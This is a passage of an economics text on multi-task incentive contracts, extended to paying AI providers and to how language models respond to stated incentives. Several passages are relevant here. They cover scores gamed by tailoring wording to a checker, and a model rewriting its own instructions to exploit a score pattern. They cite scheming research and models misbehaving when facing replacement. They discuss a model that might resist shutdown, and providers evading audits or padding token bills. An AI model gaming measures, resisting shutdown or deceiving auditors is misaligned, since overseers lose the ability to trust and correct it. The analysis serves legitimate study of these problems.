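### The slope when only one task is measurable

Most people do some work without a bonus, but when they have several tasks, a bonus for one can reduce the effort they would otherwise put into another. We therefore measure effort on each task relative to what the representative would do for a fixed wage. Let e_1 be her effort on orders and e_2 her effort on teaching. A negative e_2 means that she teaches less than she would for a fixed wage.

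An extra unit of each effort is worth B_1 and B_2 to the manufacturer. The cost to her is

C = C_11 e_1²/2 + C_12 e_1 e_2 + C_22 e_2²/2.

C_11 and C_22 play the same role as c in the single-task model. C_12 is the amount by which a unit of one effort raises the marginal cost of the other. It is positive if the tasks compete for her time and negative if doing one makes the other easier.

The manufacturer pays a + b_1x_1, where x_1 is e_1 plus noise with variance σ_1². Teaching earns her nothing, so she adjusts it until its marginal cost is zero, which gives

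e_2 = −(C_12/C_22) e_1.

Each unit of effort on orders therefore takes C_12/C_22 units away from teaching, and is worth only B_1 − B_2C_12/C_22 to the manufacturer. Substituting e_2 into the cost function turns it into De_1²/2, where D = C_11 − C_12²/C_22. This is a single-task problem with a smaller benefit and with D in place of c, so the best slope is

b_1 = (B_1 − B_2C_12/C_22) / [1 + rσ_1²(C_11 − C_12²/C_22)].

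In the table, B_1, B_2, C_11, C_22 and rσ_1² all equal 1, and only C_12 varies. Surplus is the gain over a fixed wage.

| C_12 | Best slope on orders | Change in effort on orders | Change in effort on teaching | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.857 | +1.14 | +0.57 | 0.857 |
| 0 | 0.5 | +0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.286 | +0.38 | −0.19 | 0.095 |
| 0.9 | 0.084 | +0.44 | −0.40 | 0.022 |

When C_12 is 0.5, her effort on orders responds more strongly to pay, because she can take time from teaching. This alone would raise the optimal slope from 0.5 to 0.571. But the lost teaching cancels half the benefit of her extra effort on orders, which halves the optimal slope to 0.286. A manufacturer who ignored the teaching and kept the slope at 0.5 would get a surplus of only 0.042.

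Even if the manufacturer could measure orders perfectly, the best slope with C_12 at 0.5 would be 0.5 instead of 1, so noise is not the main problem here.

The formula can also give a negative slope. If teaching were worth 3 per unit instead of 1, the slope would be −0.286, and the manufacturer would charge her for each order to push her towards teaching. In practice she could avoid the charge by hiding orders, so the best feasible slope is zero, however accurate the order count is.

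A poor measure of teaching is much better than none. Suppose the manufacturer surveys customers, and the survey has four times the noise variance of the order count. With C_12 at 0.5, the manufacturer should pay her 0.167 per unit on the survey and 0.333 on orders, and the surplus rises from 0.095 without the survey to 0.167 with it. If the survey were as precise as the order count, both slopes would be 0.4. Better measurement of teaching therefore justifies a higher commission on orders, because the manufacturer no longer has to hold the commission down to protect teaching.

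### When a flat wage is best

Holmström and Milgrom also study an agent whose cost depends only on her total effort. Suppose the representative is content to work 40 hours a week for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how she divides them. If the manufacturer asks her to spend half the time teaching, she will.

Now the manufacturer adds a small commission on orders. An hour of selling is no harder for her than an hour of teaching but earns more, so she stops teaching altogether. If the business is worth nothing without the teaching, a flat wage is best, even if she doesn't mind risk. If the manufacturer can measure both tasks, it has to pay her the same for an hour of either to keep her doing both, so the noise in the worse measure lowers both rates.

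The paper uses this to explain why home renovation contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. Commercial construction contracts often do. Commercial buyers can specify and check the quality of the work, so a builder who hurries can't easily cut corners. Homeowners have more trouble judging care and attention to detail. The paper also mentions a simpler explanation, that homeowners often change the design midway, which would cancel any agreed deadline.

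A tiny bonus has this drastic effect only because the agent is exactly indifferent between the tasks. A representative who enjoyed teaching would probably keep doing some of it under a small commission. The general formula gives a less extreme result, with the best slope slightly above zero even when C_12 is 0.9.

### Ownership and side activities

An employer can also encourage a task by making the alternatives less attractive. One way is to change who owns the long-term results. An independent sales agent who keeps her customers when she changes suppliers benefits from their goodwill, so she will look after them without a bonus. She also needs a high commission, or she would spend too much time on goodwill and too little on current sales. An employee's customers belong to the firm, so a high commission would lead her to neglect them.

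In studies of the electronics industry published in 1984 and 1985, Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein found that independent representatives, as Holmström describes them, earned only commission and could sell other manufacturers' products, while employed salespeople earned fixed wages and could not. Difficulty in measuring an individual's sales was the best predictor of which firms used employees. Most variables from a rival theory, such as the amount of firm-specific training, had no significant effect.

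Fast-food chains show a similar contrast. When Holmström and Milgrom wrote, firms such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 percent of their stores and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid at most 10 percent of sales in royalties and kept the remainder, while the managers of company-owned stores typically had no explicit incentive based on sales or profit. The stores were otherwise very similar. Holmström and Milgrom knew of both patterns when they published their model, so its fit with them is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

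An employer can also ban side activities. Suppose an hour of selling brings the manufacturer $100, and the representative could use working hours for personal business. The first hour of it each week is worth $130 to her, the second $90, the third $50 and the fourth $10. In the model her total hours depend only on her commission, so each hour of personal business means an hour less of selling. Ideally she would spend one hour a week on it, because only the first hour is worth more than $100, but a ban is easier to enforce than a limit.

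If her commission is 40 percent, she earns $40 from an hour of selling, so she spends three hours on personal business. Those hours are worth $270 to her but would have produced $300 in sales, so the manufacturer should ban personal business. At 60 percent, she spends only two hours on it. They are worth $220 to her and would have produced $200 in sales, so the manufacturer should allow it.

An agent with strong incentives should therefore have more freedom, and one whose work is hard to measure should face more rules. Holmström and Milgrom see the rigid rules of bureaucracies as a reasonable response to poor measurement. They also predict that people who work from home will depend more on performance pay.

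### Dividing tasks into jobs

Suppose the manufacturer has two representatives who are each content to work 40 hours for a fixed wage. If both sell and teach, the manufacturer can't pay either of them a commission. If one does all the teaching and the other all the selling, the teacher can keep a fixed wage while the seller earns a commission and works longer than 40 hours. Customers get as much teaching as before, and the manufacturer gets more orders.

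Holmström and Milgrom proved a general version of this for two identical agents and a large number of small tasks. One agent should take all the tasks that are hard to measure relative to the attention they need, and the other should take the rest. The first should have weaker incentives and a lighter workload. The agents should not share responsibility for any task, because both would then bear the risk from the same noisy measure.

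They caution that their model exaggerates an employer's freedom to divide up work. For example, a pieceworker can always work faster by taking less care, and the employer can't assign the care to someone else. The rule of individual responsibility also has exceptions. Corts (2007) compares it with teams, whose members share tasks and are paid for the group's results. Teams expose their members to more risk, but are best when compensating them for this risk costs little enough or when the conflict between tasks is severe.

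A chief executive's decisions about where to spend the firm's money are especially hard to divide. In *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026) consider a board that wants both profits and social impact, and can measure profits fairly well but impact only badly. Tying the chief executive's pay strongly to profits makes him neglect impact, while tying it strongly to measured impact makes him improve the ratings instead of the impact itself. If the board weakens the profit incentive, he makes less use of his private knowledge of which projects will pay off.

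Their solution is to appoint a manager who cares more about impact than the board does. The board can then give him a strong incentive to make profits, which stops him from pursuing impact too far. In their model, a manager with a stronger bias towards impact should receive a stronger profit incentive and a weaker impact incentive.

They suggest that this could explain why hospitals tie their chief executives' pay mainly to financial results. The same pattern would also appear if boards paid for whatever was easiest to measure, so it doesn't show which explanation is right. Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole had reached a different conclusion in 2016 with a model in which managers know their own motivation and employers don't. In that model, people who care more about impact choose profit incentives that are weaker than or as strong as those others choose.

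### Distortion and noise

The order count leaves out teaching, and other measures reward effort that is worth nothing to the principal. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes performance measures by their distortion, which is poor alignment with what the principal wants, and their risk, which comes from noise.

Suppose the principal's benefit is f_1e_1 + f_2e_2, the measure is g_1e_1 + g_2e_2 plus noise, and the two efforts cost the agent (e_1² + e_2²)/2. If pay rises at rate b with the measure, she chooses e_1 = bg_1 and e_2 = bg_2. The slope therefore determines how hard she works, but the measure alone determines how she divides her effort. The best slope is

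b = (f_1g_1 + f_2g_2)/(g_1² + g_2² + rσ²).

Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, showed that the surplus under this slope is the first-best surplus multiplied by two fractions:

- alignment: (f_1g_1 + f_2g_2)² / [(f_1² + f_2²)(g_1² + g_2²)];
- precision: 1/[1 + rσ²/(g_1² + g_2²)].

The noise variance σ² appears only in the second. Alignment is 1 if the measure rewards the tasks in proportion to their value to the principal, and 0 if paying for the measure produces nothing of value.

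Suppose the representative can win real orders or persuade friendly customers to place orders they will later cancel. Only real orders have value, so f_1 = 1 and f_2 = 0, but the manufacturer's count includes both, so g_1 = g_2 = 1. Alignment is 0.5. If rσ² is 2, precision is also 0.5, and the manufacturer gets a quarter of the first-best surplus. The manufacturer can improve precision by averaging several independent readings of the same work.

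| Readings averaged | Best slope | Share of first-best surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.45 | 45% |
| 100 | 0.495 | 49.5% |
| No noise at all | 0.5 | 50% |

With enough readings, the manufacturer knows her total effort exactly, but half of it still goes into orders that customers will cancel. Averaging over 100 similar weeks cuts the standard deviation of the error to a tenth of a single week's, so the manufacturer can estimate her usual total effort quite precisely, but it still can't tell how much of that effort went into real orders.

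The principal also cannot solve the problem by selling the job to a risk-neutral agent, because no contract in this setting can depend on the true benefit.

A good performance measure has to encourage valuable actions, whether or not it usually moves with value. For example, a division's earnings and its firm's share price may be closely correlated because both rise and fall with the business cycle. But earnings reflect only short-term actions, as Gibbons explains, so a manager paid on earnings would neglect long-term ones.

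Reducing noise can increase distortion. Comparing representatives filters out luck that they share, in line with the informativeness principle, but it also gives them a reason not to help one another. Holmström similarly argues that oil executives would have less reason to consider the oil price when they invest if changes in the price had no effect on their pay.

A distorted measure is sometimes better than a perfectly aligned one. When doing one task makes the other easier, the agent tends to do some of both whatever the measure rewards, so distortion matters less. In an example of this kind, Budde compares a perfectly aligned measure with a distorted one that has twice the noise variance but responds to both tasks. The distorted measure gives the higher surplus if the agent is risk-averse enough.

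Kaarboe and Olsen find that more distortion in performance measures can call for stronger pay incentives when the model also includes career concerns and the ratchet effect.

The American bank Wells Fargo used a precise but badly distorted measure of performance. It rewarded branch managers for selling more products to existing customers and measured their performance daily. When the bank raised its sales goals, some managers opened accounts without customers' knowledge. These accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, according to figures Holmström cites, and it paid $185 million in penalties.

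He gives a similar example from public schools in Atlanta, where test results affected teachers and schools. Investigators found cheating on the 2009 tests at 44 of 56 schools, and found that 178 teachers and principals had corrected pupils' answers.

Such scandals show that distortion can be severe, but not how common or costly it is in ordinary jobs. Output rose under piece rates at the windscreen company, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that strong incentives usually backfire. Gibbons accepts that result but points out that few jobs are as narrowly defined and easy to monitor as fitting windscreens.

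## Who the agent is when the work goes to an AI

Suppose the pump manufacturer has an AI agent prepare bids instead of its representative. An AI agent is software, usually built around a language model, that can plan a task and carry it out with tools such as a web browser or a spreadsheet. The manufacturer still sees the bids but not the care that went into them. It is less clear whom or what a contract should motivate, because the manufacturer now depends on both a firm and a piece of software.

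### Three relations

The manufacturer pays an AI provider, the firm that runs the software, so the contract is between two businesses and the provider takes the hidden action. For example, the provider could use a cheaper model than the manufacturer expects, or cut the computing time for each bid. *A Principal-Agent Model for Ethical AI* (Yoo and Giannetti) describes a similar relation, in which the user offers the system's developer a contract that specifies how closely the system should follow ethical objectives.

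A developer, which may also be the provider, trains the model. A training algorithm scores the model's attempts and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score, called the training reward, stands in for pay because the developer decides in advance how it depends on results, but the model receives nothing it could save or spend.

The manufacturer's staff give the finished model instructions. Nobody pays it for this work, and its training is normally over, so the staff's praise or complaints don't change it.

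These relations are easy to confuse because a poor bid looks much the same whatever caused it. The provider may have saved on computing, training may have favoured impressive wording over correct prices, or the staff may have forgotten to mention a deadline. A better contract with the provider directly addresses only the first cause. It affects training only if the provider trains the model itself or can switch to a different model.

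### The conditions of the 1987 model

The table compares the three relations with the conditions under which Holmström and Milgrom found that linear pay is best.

| | Client and AI provider | Developer and model in training | User and deployed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Money | Training reward | None |
| Aversion to risk | Small for a large firm | None if the algorithm maximises average reward | Nothing at stake |
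| Cost of effort | Computing and staff, in money | None unless the reward includes one | Falls on the provider or the user |
| Ability to refuse | Yes | No | Can decline a request, but not in favour of a better offer |
| Liability | Up to the firm's assets, or less by contract | No floor under the score | Owns nothing |
| Continuity between tasks | The firm remembers past results | Past scores shape later behaviour | Often none |

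A large provider with many clients has little reason to fear a loss on one contract. If r were a thousand times smaller than in the numerical example for the continuous model, the best slope would rise from 0.5 to 0.999. But a provider can spread risk over its clients less easily when the same model does all their work, because one flaw can spoil many bids at once. If it has 1,000 such contracts and any two results have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of its total income is about 100 times what it would be if the results were independent. The slope that maximises the combined surplus of the provider and its clients then falls to 0.91.

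One of the 1987 assumptions is that effort costs money, which is more literally true of the provider than of most people. A model in training bears no such cost, so any positive slope favours the same behaviour. Doubling every reward, for example, leaves the highest-scoring behaviour unchanged. Effort is penalised only if the developer builds a penalty into the score, for instance by deducting points for long answers. The developer then has to decide how much weight to give each part of the score, which is closer to the problem of several tasks than to choosing a single slope.

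A model can't leave its training, so the developer has no participation constraint to satisfy and no risk premium to pay. A deployed model may decline a request, but it does so because of its training, and a higher offer gives it no reason to accept.

If an AI's work causes a loss, only a person or a firm can pay for it. Kolt (2026) notes in *Governing AI Agents* that a leading American statement of agency law requires an agent to be an individual, an organisation or another entity that can hold rights and owe obligations. Even if a model could legally be an agent, it couldn't pay damages if it owned nothing.

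The agent in the 1987 paper sees each result before she chooses again. A deployed model that prepares each bid in a separate session has no record of how the earlier bids went, so it can't reduce its effort after reaching a quota, as the representative did. The provider sees the results and controls the computing time, so it can give later bids less of it once the quota is met.

Some newer agents keep a memory and an account from one task to the next. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, proposes treating them somewhat like employees, with computing budgets and permissions that depend on their verified record. In a simulation, this scheme returned 16.67 units of value per unit of cost, compared with 7.09 for an agent with fixed resources and instructions. But Su programmed the simulated agent to weigh effort against reward, so the simulation can't show whether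 real models would respond this way. Removing the rewards for long service changed the return by only 0.1 percent, so continuity contributed little to the gain.

### An agent that does not mind risk

When r is zero, the slope formula gives 1 no matter how noisy the results are, so the client should sell the job to the provider for a fixed fee. With c = 1, the client can collect the whole first-best surplus of 0.5 this way.

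This arrangement requires a provider that is able and willing to lose money. Suppose instead that the provider won't pay a fee in advance, so the client can only offer it a share b of the result, which is never negative. The provider's effort is b, and the client keeps

(1 − b) × b,

which is largest when b is 0.5. The client then gets 0.25, and the provider gets 0.125 after paying for its effort. Their combined surplus is 0.375 instead of 0.5. Economists call the provider's 0.125 an agency rent, meaning that it receives more than it needs to accept the job.

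This slope happens to match the risk-averse representative's, but less noise would not raise it, because the client keeps it low to avoid giving away too much of the result.

Even a provider with unlimited funds should not face a slope of 1 if the client measures the wrong thing. Suppose the manufacturer pays according to the score that an automatic checker gives each bid. The provider can improve the bids or adjust their wording to suit the checker. Both raise the score equally, but only better bids are worth anything to the manufacturer. Improving the bids at a rate e_1 costs the provider e_1²/2, while adjusting the wording at a rate e_2 costs q × e_2²/2, so gaming the checker is cheap when q is low.

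If pay rises at rate b with the score, the provider chooses e_1 = b and e_2 = b/q. The combined surplus is

b − (b²/2)(1 + 1/q),

and the best slope is q/(1 + q). The surplus, as a share of the first best, turns out to be the same fraction.

| Cost of gaming compared with real work (q) | Best slope | Share of first-best surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 20% |
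| 0.1 | 0.09 | 9% |

These figures don't depend on risk aversion or noise. If gaming costs a quarter as much as real work and the manufacturer still sets the slope at 1, the surplus is −1.5, so both sides together would be better off without the contract. A provider would have a low q if its software could cheaply produce many versions of a bid and try each on a copy of the checker.

Training is simpler in one respect, because the developer can make a score as low as it likes, so no minimum payment limits the incentive. The remaining obstacle is measurement.

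### How far agency theory carries over

The economist Robin Hanson has argued that the burden of proof lies with those who expect AI agents to be radically different from the agents in the existing literature. He was responding to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who fears that AI systems will gradually gain influence while people lose it. Hanson took this to imply enormous agency rents, but Christiano's scenario requires only ordinary ones, provided that AI systems can accumulate them, perhaps as computing time instead of money. Agency theory can help estimate how large a rent will be, but it doesn't predict what the agent will do with it.

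The literature is also a poor guide to accidents that the principal did not foresee. In most models, the principal knows every action the agent could take, which rules out such accidents. Carroll's model is a partial exception, but its agent still can't cause the principal a loss greater than the output. Few models have an agent more capable than the principal, and nearly all assume that somebody can enforce the contract.

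Kolt, a legal scholar, is more doubtful than Hanson. He accepts that AI agents raise the familiar problems of hidden information and disloyalty but argues that the usual remedies may not work. Profit shares and bonuses rely on self-interest, which he says AI agents arguably lack. A developer could make an agent care about money, but Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to resolve. Fines and prison likewise don't deter a model that values neither money nor freedom, and a model that did value its freedom might resist being switched off.

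Kolt also argues that the problem with AI agents is often competence rather than motivation. A customer service agent that misstates a company's policy in an unfamiliar situation may be unable to do better. In the linear model, such an agent has a very high c, so even a slope of 1 produces little extra effort.

These objections apply mainly to the model. A provider responds to fees and fines as other firms do, and it can address complaints about competence by choosing or training a better model. Kolt himself cites the argument that AI producers may be very sensitive to their reputation.

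Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, want to apply the theory directly to models, including systems in which one model supervises others. Each subordinate model works from text that the supervisor may not have seen, and may reveal only part of its reasoning. Its parameters are also very hard to interpret. Rauba and colleagues argue that if its goals also conflict with the supervisor's, this is a principal-agent problem, which economists already have some tools for dealing with.

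They acknowledge that missing information does no harm if every model reports truthfully, so their case depends on conflicting goals. As evidence of such conflicts, they cite research on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goal, and simulations in which models misbehaved when they faced replacement. These experiments show that conflicts can arise, but not how common they are when a supervisor delegates routine work.

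The most useful distinction here is between hidden action and adverse selection, in which the agent knows something about itself that the principal does not. A client who worries that a good model will cut corners needs to monitor its work or reward results, while one who doesn't know whether the model is good needs a test that a bad model would fail. Monitoring and testing are easier to apply to models than bonuses are, because they don't require the model to value anything the client can offer.

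Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compare a reward to an incomplete contract, one that doesn't cover every situation. Most employment contracts are incomplete. If the representative's contract doesn't mention bribing a customer, she still knows she mustn't, and a court would agree. A training algorithm that counts only orders doesn't account for such unwritten rules, so the developer has to supply whatever the reward leaves out.

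### Experiments with stated incentives

In two studies of models that are now old, researchers tested whether a model responds when told that an action will earn or cost it something. In 2023, Steve Phelps and Rebecca Ranson had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 act as shopping agents and found that both overrode their principal's objectives. GPT-4, the newer model, responded less flexibly to changes in who knew what. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, tested models in standard economic games. GPT-4o cooperated excessively and responded little to incentives, while o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, came closer to maximising its payoff.

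In the preprint *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) tested five newer models. In the most controlled experiment, a model could either answer its own question for a sure 0.35, or give that up and pay a cost k to discover a danger hidden from its partner. Discovering the danger guaranteed a team success worth 1 in total, of which the model received a share α. Judged by its own payoff, the model should therefore investigate only if α is greater than 0.35 + k. For example, with a cost of 0.10 and a share of 0.40, investigating would leave the model 0.05 worse off but the team 0.55 better off.

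Each model made 3,015 decisions with different costs and shares. GPT-5.6 Sol never investigated when doing so would lose it 0.05 and always did when it would gain 0.05. Nemotron-3 Ultra was almost identical, investigating in none of 405 cases just below the threshold and in 404 of 405 just above it. No money changed hands, and the private payoff was the objective Malenfant assigned, so these models may just have been following instructions accurately.

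Other models departed from the assigned objective. Fable 5 investigated in 97.9 percent of the cases where it stood to lose, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 46.3 percent. Both had answered every question about the payoffs correctly, so this was not the incompetence Kolt describes. In their explanations, they sometimes acknowledged the private loss and prioritized keeping the partner safe.

A model's response also depended on the setting. In a fuller version of the game, in which the partner was another model instead of a script, Fable 5 investigated 55.6 percent of the time when investigating was free and 5.6 percent of the time when it cost 0.15. A measure of a model's sensitivity to incentives in one task may therefore not hold in another.

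Su tested whether an appeal to self-interest makes a model work better. Two models attempted 60 office tasks, such as finding a free slot in several people's calendars. Half of the runs used neutral instructions, and the other half added a message that the model's bonus and continued employment depended on success. With fixed resources, the success rate was 90 percent with the neutral instructions and 86.7 percent with the added message, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.62).

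Su concludes that wording has no effect, but the experiment is too small to provide much evidence against a moderate benefit from persuasive wording. The model had extra resources in 120 of the 240 runs and succeeded in all of them, whichever wording it received. In the other 120, the neutral wording failed on only six of the 60 tasks, so the persuasive wording could have improved only those six. Even if it had succeeded on five of them and caused no new failures, an exact paired test would have given p = 0.06.

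On the more valuable tasks, the system used a larger model with more reasoning time, and every task allowed a second attempt with feedback after a failure. The extra resources raised success to 100 percent, at 4.8 times the cost. Su treats this as evidence that real incentives work better than words alone, but it is more like hiring a better worker than motivating the same one.

Malenfant and Su also tested different kinds of response. Malenfant's models chose between two actions they could carry out equally well, and the stated payoffs determined which was better. Su's models already had a clear goal, and the promised bonus gave them no information about how to reach it. Stating payoffs can evidently influence what some models choose, but it remains open whether it can make them try harder.

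### Whether a contract needs an agent with interests

The representative prepares her bids carefully because she wants the money. If a model wants nothing, a contract may seem unable to motivate it.

This objection is largely right about wages offered to a deployed model. Su writes that "we cannot pay a language model", and argues that an incentive can work only by changing what an agent can do, what it gets or what it believes. A promised bonus changes at most what the model believes, and only if the model believes the promise.

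But an agent without interests would have no reason to shirk either. Holmström and Milgrom's worker, who was content to work 40 hours for a fixed wage, divided her time however the employer asked. An AI model with no preferences at all would be even easier to direct, since the user could get its best work by asking for it. Mistakes and unclear instructions would remain, but hidden action would not be a problem.

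The case is harder when a model's training has left it with tendencies that work like interests. Fable 5's concern for its partner was stronger than the payoff Malenfant assigned, and no bonus could have overridden it. That concern was benign, but a user who faced a less welcome tendency would have to rely on instructions, restrictions and checks, or on the developer to train it away.

Training works whether or not the model wants the reward, because the algorithm favours high-scoring behaviour either way. Malenfant gives a small example of the same process with written instructions instead of training. Muse Spark 1.1 repeatedly revised its own instructions based on its scores in the fuller game. The team's success rate rose from 22.2 to 100 percent, while the model almost stopped investigating. In the practice games, the dangerous option always had the highest visible value, so the new instructions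 were to avoid whichever option had the highest visible value. Success fell to 12.5 percent when Malenfant removed this pattern and to zero when he reversed it, whereas the original instructions achieved 89.1 and 100 percent in the same tests.

The objection doesn't apply when the agent is the provider. A firm that keeps whatever it doesn't spend on computing has an incentive to spend less, and a client can change that incentive by changing how it pays the firm.

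## Paying the firms that supply AI agents

The pump manufacturer can't easily tell when its AI provider has used a cheaper model than promised, because even the best model sometimes prepares a poor bid. The provider can also bill for more work than the model did.

### What clients pay for

Language models read and write text in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) reports that most providers charge a fixed price per token, citing the price lists of Google and OpenAI. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) describes automatically renewing subscriptions and payment for use as two usual arrangements.

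A seller can also charge for each user (a "seat"), each completed task or each successful outcome. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) says payment for tokens or computing is still the standard. It cites a 2026 position paper by Yuheng Bu and Yueyuan Ma that urges sellers to tie prices more closely to outcomes. None of these papers reports how many sellers already do this.

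Each basis for payment gives the provider a different way to gain at the client's expense.

| The client pays for | What the provider can do |
|---|---|
| Tokens | Lengthen answers, overstate the number of tokens, or use a cheaper model |
| Seats or months | Spend less computing on each user |
| Completed tasks | Do the least that counts as complete |
| Successful outcomes | Use a cheaper model that succeeds almost as often, or game the measure of success |

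A monthly fee has a slope of zero in the linear model, which means that pay does not depend on the result. Pay per token doesn't depend on the result either, but varies with how much work the provider reports doing.

### Padding the bill

The same text can be divided into tokens in several ways. In Artola Velasco and colleagues' example, a user asks for the oldest city in the world, and the model produces "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report four tokens, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much for the same word.

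If the price is r per token, each token costs c to produce, and the provider reports n′ tokens when the model produced n, its profit is

rn′ − cn.

Each extra token the provider reports adds r to its profit, because reporting it costs nothing. Like the sales representative who wanted to book one large order as two small ones, the provider gains by splitting the same text into more tokens in its report, and the client can't see how the model actually divided the text.

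Competition can strengthen the temptation to overreport tokens. A dishonest provider could charge 20 percent less per token than an honest rival and report 25 percent more tokens. It would appear cheaper while earning as much from each answer as the rival does.

Clients could demand to see how likely the model was to produce each token. An unusual division such as "Da", "ma", "s", "cus" would then look suspicious. Artola Velasco and colleagues proved that finding the longest division that still looks plausible is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case quickly. But a dishonest provider doesn't need the longest one. The same paper describes a simple program that splits a few tokens, checks whether the result is plausible, and reports the true tokens if it isn't.

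With a small Llama model, this program overcharged users by up to 11.2 percent when the model could choose from a very wide range of tokens, and by up to 1.8 and 0.28 percent with two narrower ranges. The extra revenue exceeded the cost of the check across a wide span of profit margins. The settings used for these results make a model's wording more random than usual, as in creative writing.

A provider has no incentive to misreport how the text was divided into tokens if the division doesn't affect the price. Single characters are tokens too, so the provider can always report "ascus" as five separate letters. If the five letters together cost more than the single token "ascus", the provider gains by splitting the word, and if they cost less, it gains by reporting separate letters as one token. The price of every token must therefore equal the total price of its characters. The simplest such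 rule is to charge the same price for every character.

To keep its average profit margin, a provider can set its price per character by multiplying its price per token by the average number of tokens per character. In a test with an average margin of 20 percent, 92.4 percent of answers were still profitable under this rule. The losses came from answers with few characters per token, such as those in languages other than English.

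Artola Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that a provider paid by the character can still make its model write longer answers. They show that padding would be profitable, but not that any provider does it. A large provider that padded would risk its reputation, but they argue that smaller ones have less to lose, and that firms in other industries have cheated despite the risk, as carmakers did with emissions data.

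### Detecting a cheaper model

Paying by the character doesn't stop the provider from using a cheaper model for some or all requests. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) gives the example of a firm that answers 95 percent of requests with its large model and the rest with a small one. *API-TAIL* (2026) treats such low rates of substitution as the hard case for an auditor, because the provider saves money while most answers stay the same.

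An auditor can compare a provider's answers with those of a known copy of the model. But honest providers run the same model with different settings, so a good audit has to distinguish a change in settings from a substituted model. The audit in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged 78 percent of substitutions and 8 percent of small, honest changes in settings.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 providers substitute a cheaper model and the other 950 only change their settings. One such audit of each provider would flag 39 of the 50 dishonest providers and 76 of the 950 honest ones, so about two thirds of the accusations would be false. Repeating the audit would help if its errors were independent.

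A provider might also recognise the auditor's questions and answer them with the promised model, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns. For services that mix models, *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests a method for estimating the share of requests sent to a substitute. A partial refund could be based on that estimate.

### Paying for quality

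The client can also leave the choice of AI model to the provider and pay for good results. In Saig and colleagues' model, an automatic evaluator scores each answer, for example by running tests on code, and pay depends on the score. The provider is risk-neutral, and pay can't be negative. Both assumptions are the default in *Algorithmic Contract Theory* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2024), a survey of computer scientists' work on contracts.

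The simplest case has two models and an evaluator that only passes or fails each answer. Velasevic and colleagues take figures for two older models from a public leaderboard of software-repair tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 61 percent of the tasks at a cost of $27.03 each, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 50 percent at $8.05 each. (These costs are the prices of using the models online. They apply to a provider that buys access to a model, and probably overstate the costs of a developer that runs its own.)

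Suppose the client pays w for a success and nothing for a failure. The provider prefers the better model if

0.61w − 27.03 ≥ 0.50w − 8.05,

so w must be at least 18.98/0.11, or about $173. The client then pays $105 per task on average, and the provider makes a profit of $78 with either model. To get the worse model, the client would only have to pay $16.10 per success, or $8.05 per task on average.

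The better model therefore costs the client an extra $97 per task, although it costs the provider only an extra $19. It solves 11 more tasks in every hundred, so the client should pay for it only if a solved task is worth more than about $884. If the client could see which model the provider used, the better model would be worthwhile whenever a solved task was worth more than $173.

Saig and colleagues show that setting the best payments amounts to designing a statistical test of which model the provider used. In the example, a success counts as evidence of the better model. The worse model passes this test half the time, a false positive rate of 0.50, and the better model fails it with probability 0.39, the false negative rate. If d is the difference in cost between the models, then

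- the lowest possible maximum payment is d/(1 − false positives − false negatives), or 18.98/0.11 = $173;
- the lowest possible average payment is d/(1 − false positives/true positives), or 18.98/(1 − 0.50/0.61) = $105.

They proved that the same formulas hold for any number of models and scores if the client uses the test with the smallest errors and judges it against the alternative model that is hardest to rule out. With more than two scores, the two goals can require different tests.

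The client needs only an upper limit on d, not the provider's exact costs, which are usually private. A looser limit makes the contract more expensive. In experiments with three sizes of CodeLlama, a model for writing programs, not knowing the costs raised payments by about 15 percent. Payments were higher for the easier set of programming problems because the models' success rates were closer together, which made the models harder to tell apart.

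Saig and colleagues also used GPT-4's scores, from 1 to 10, for answers in conversation. Among contracts that never pay less for a higher score, the one with the lowest maximum payment had three payment levels. It paid nothing for the worst answers, a basic amount for most others and extra for the best. Uncertainty about costs raised its maximum payment by only 1.7 percent.

These experiments used models from the Llama 2 generation and rough estimates of energy costs. More importantly, Saig and colleagues assume the provider can choose only which model to use and can't tailor its answers to the evaluator as it could with the manufacturer's bid checker.

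### Choosing a model and a token budget

A provider usually decides how long a model should work as well as which model to use. Sreenivas and Larson include both choices, and pay the provider a constant share b of the value of the result. If a model uses x tokens, its quality is

M(1 − e^(−kx)),

where M is the highest quality it can reach and k measures how quickly it gets there. The first tokens improve the result most. Suppose each unit of quality is worth 1 to the client, and each token costs the provider c. The provider then maximises

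bM(1 − e^(−kx)) − cx.

It adds tokens until the last one earns just what it costs, so bMke^(−kx) = c. The first token adds Mk to quality and earns the provider bMk. It therefore does no work at all unless b is above the activation threshold

τ = c/(Mk).

Above this threshold, it uses (1/k) ln(b/τ) tokens and quality reaches M(1 − τ/b). The client keeps

(1 − b) × M(1 − τ/b) = M(1 + τ − b − τ/b).

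Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives τ/b² = 1, so the best share for a single model is

b = √τ.

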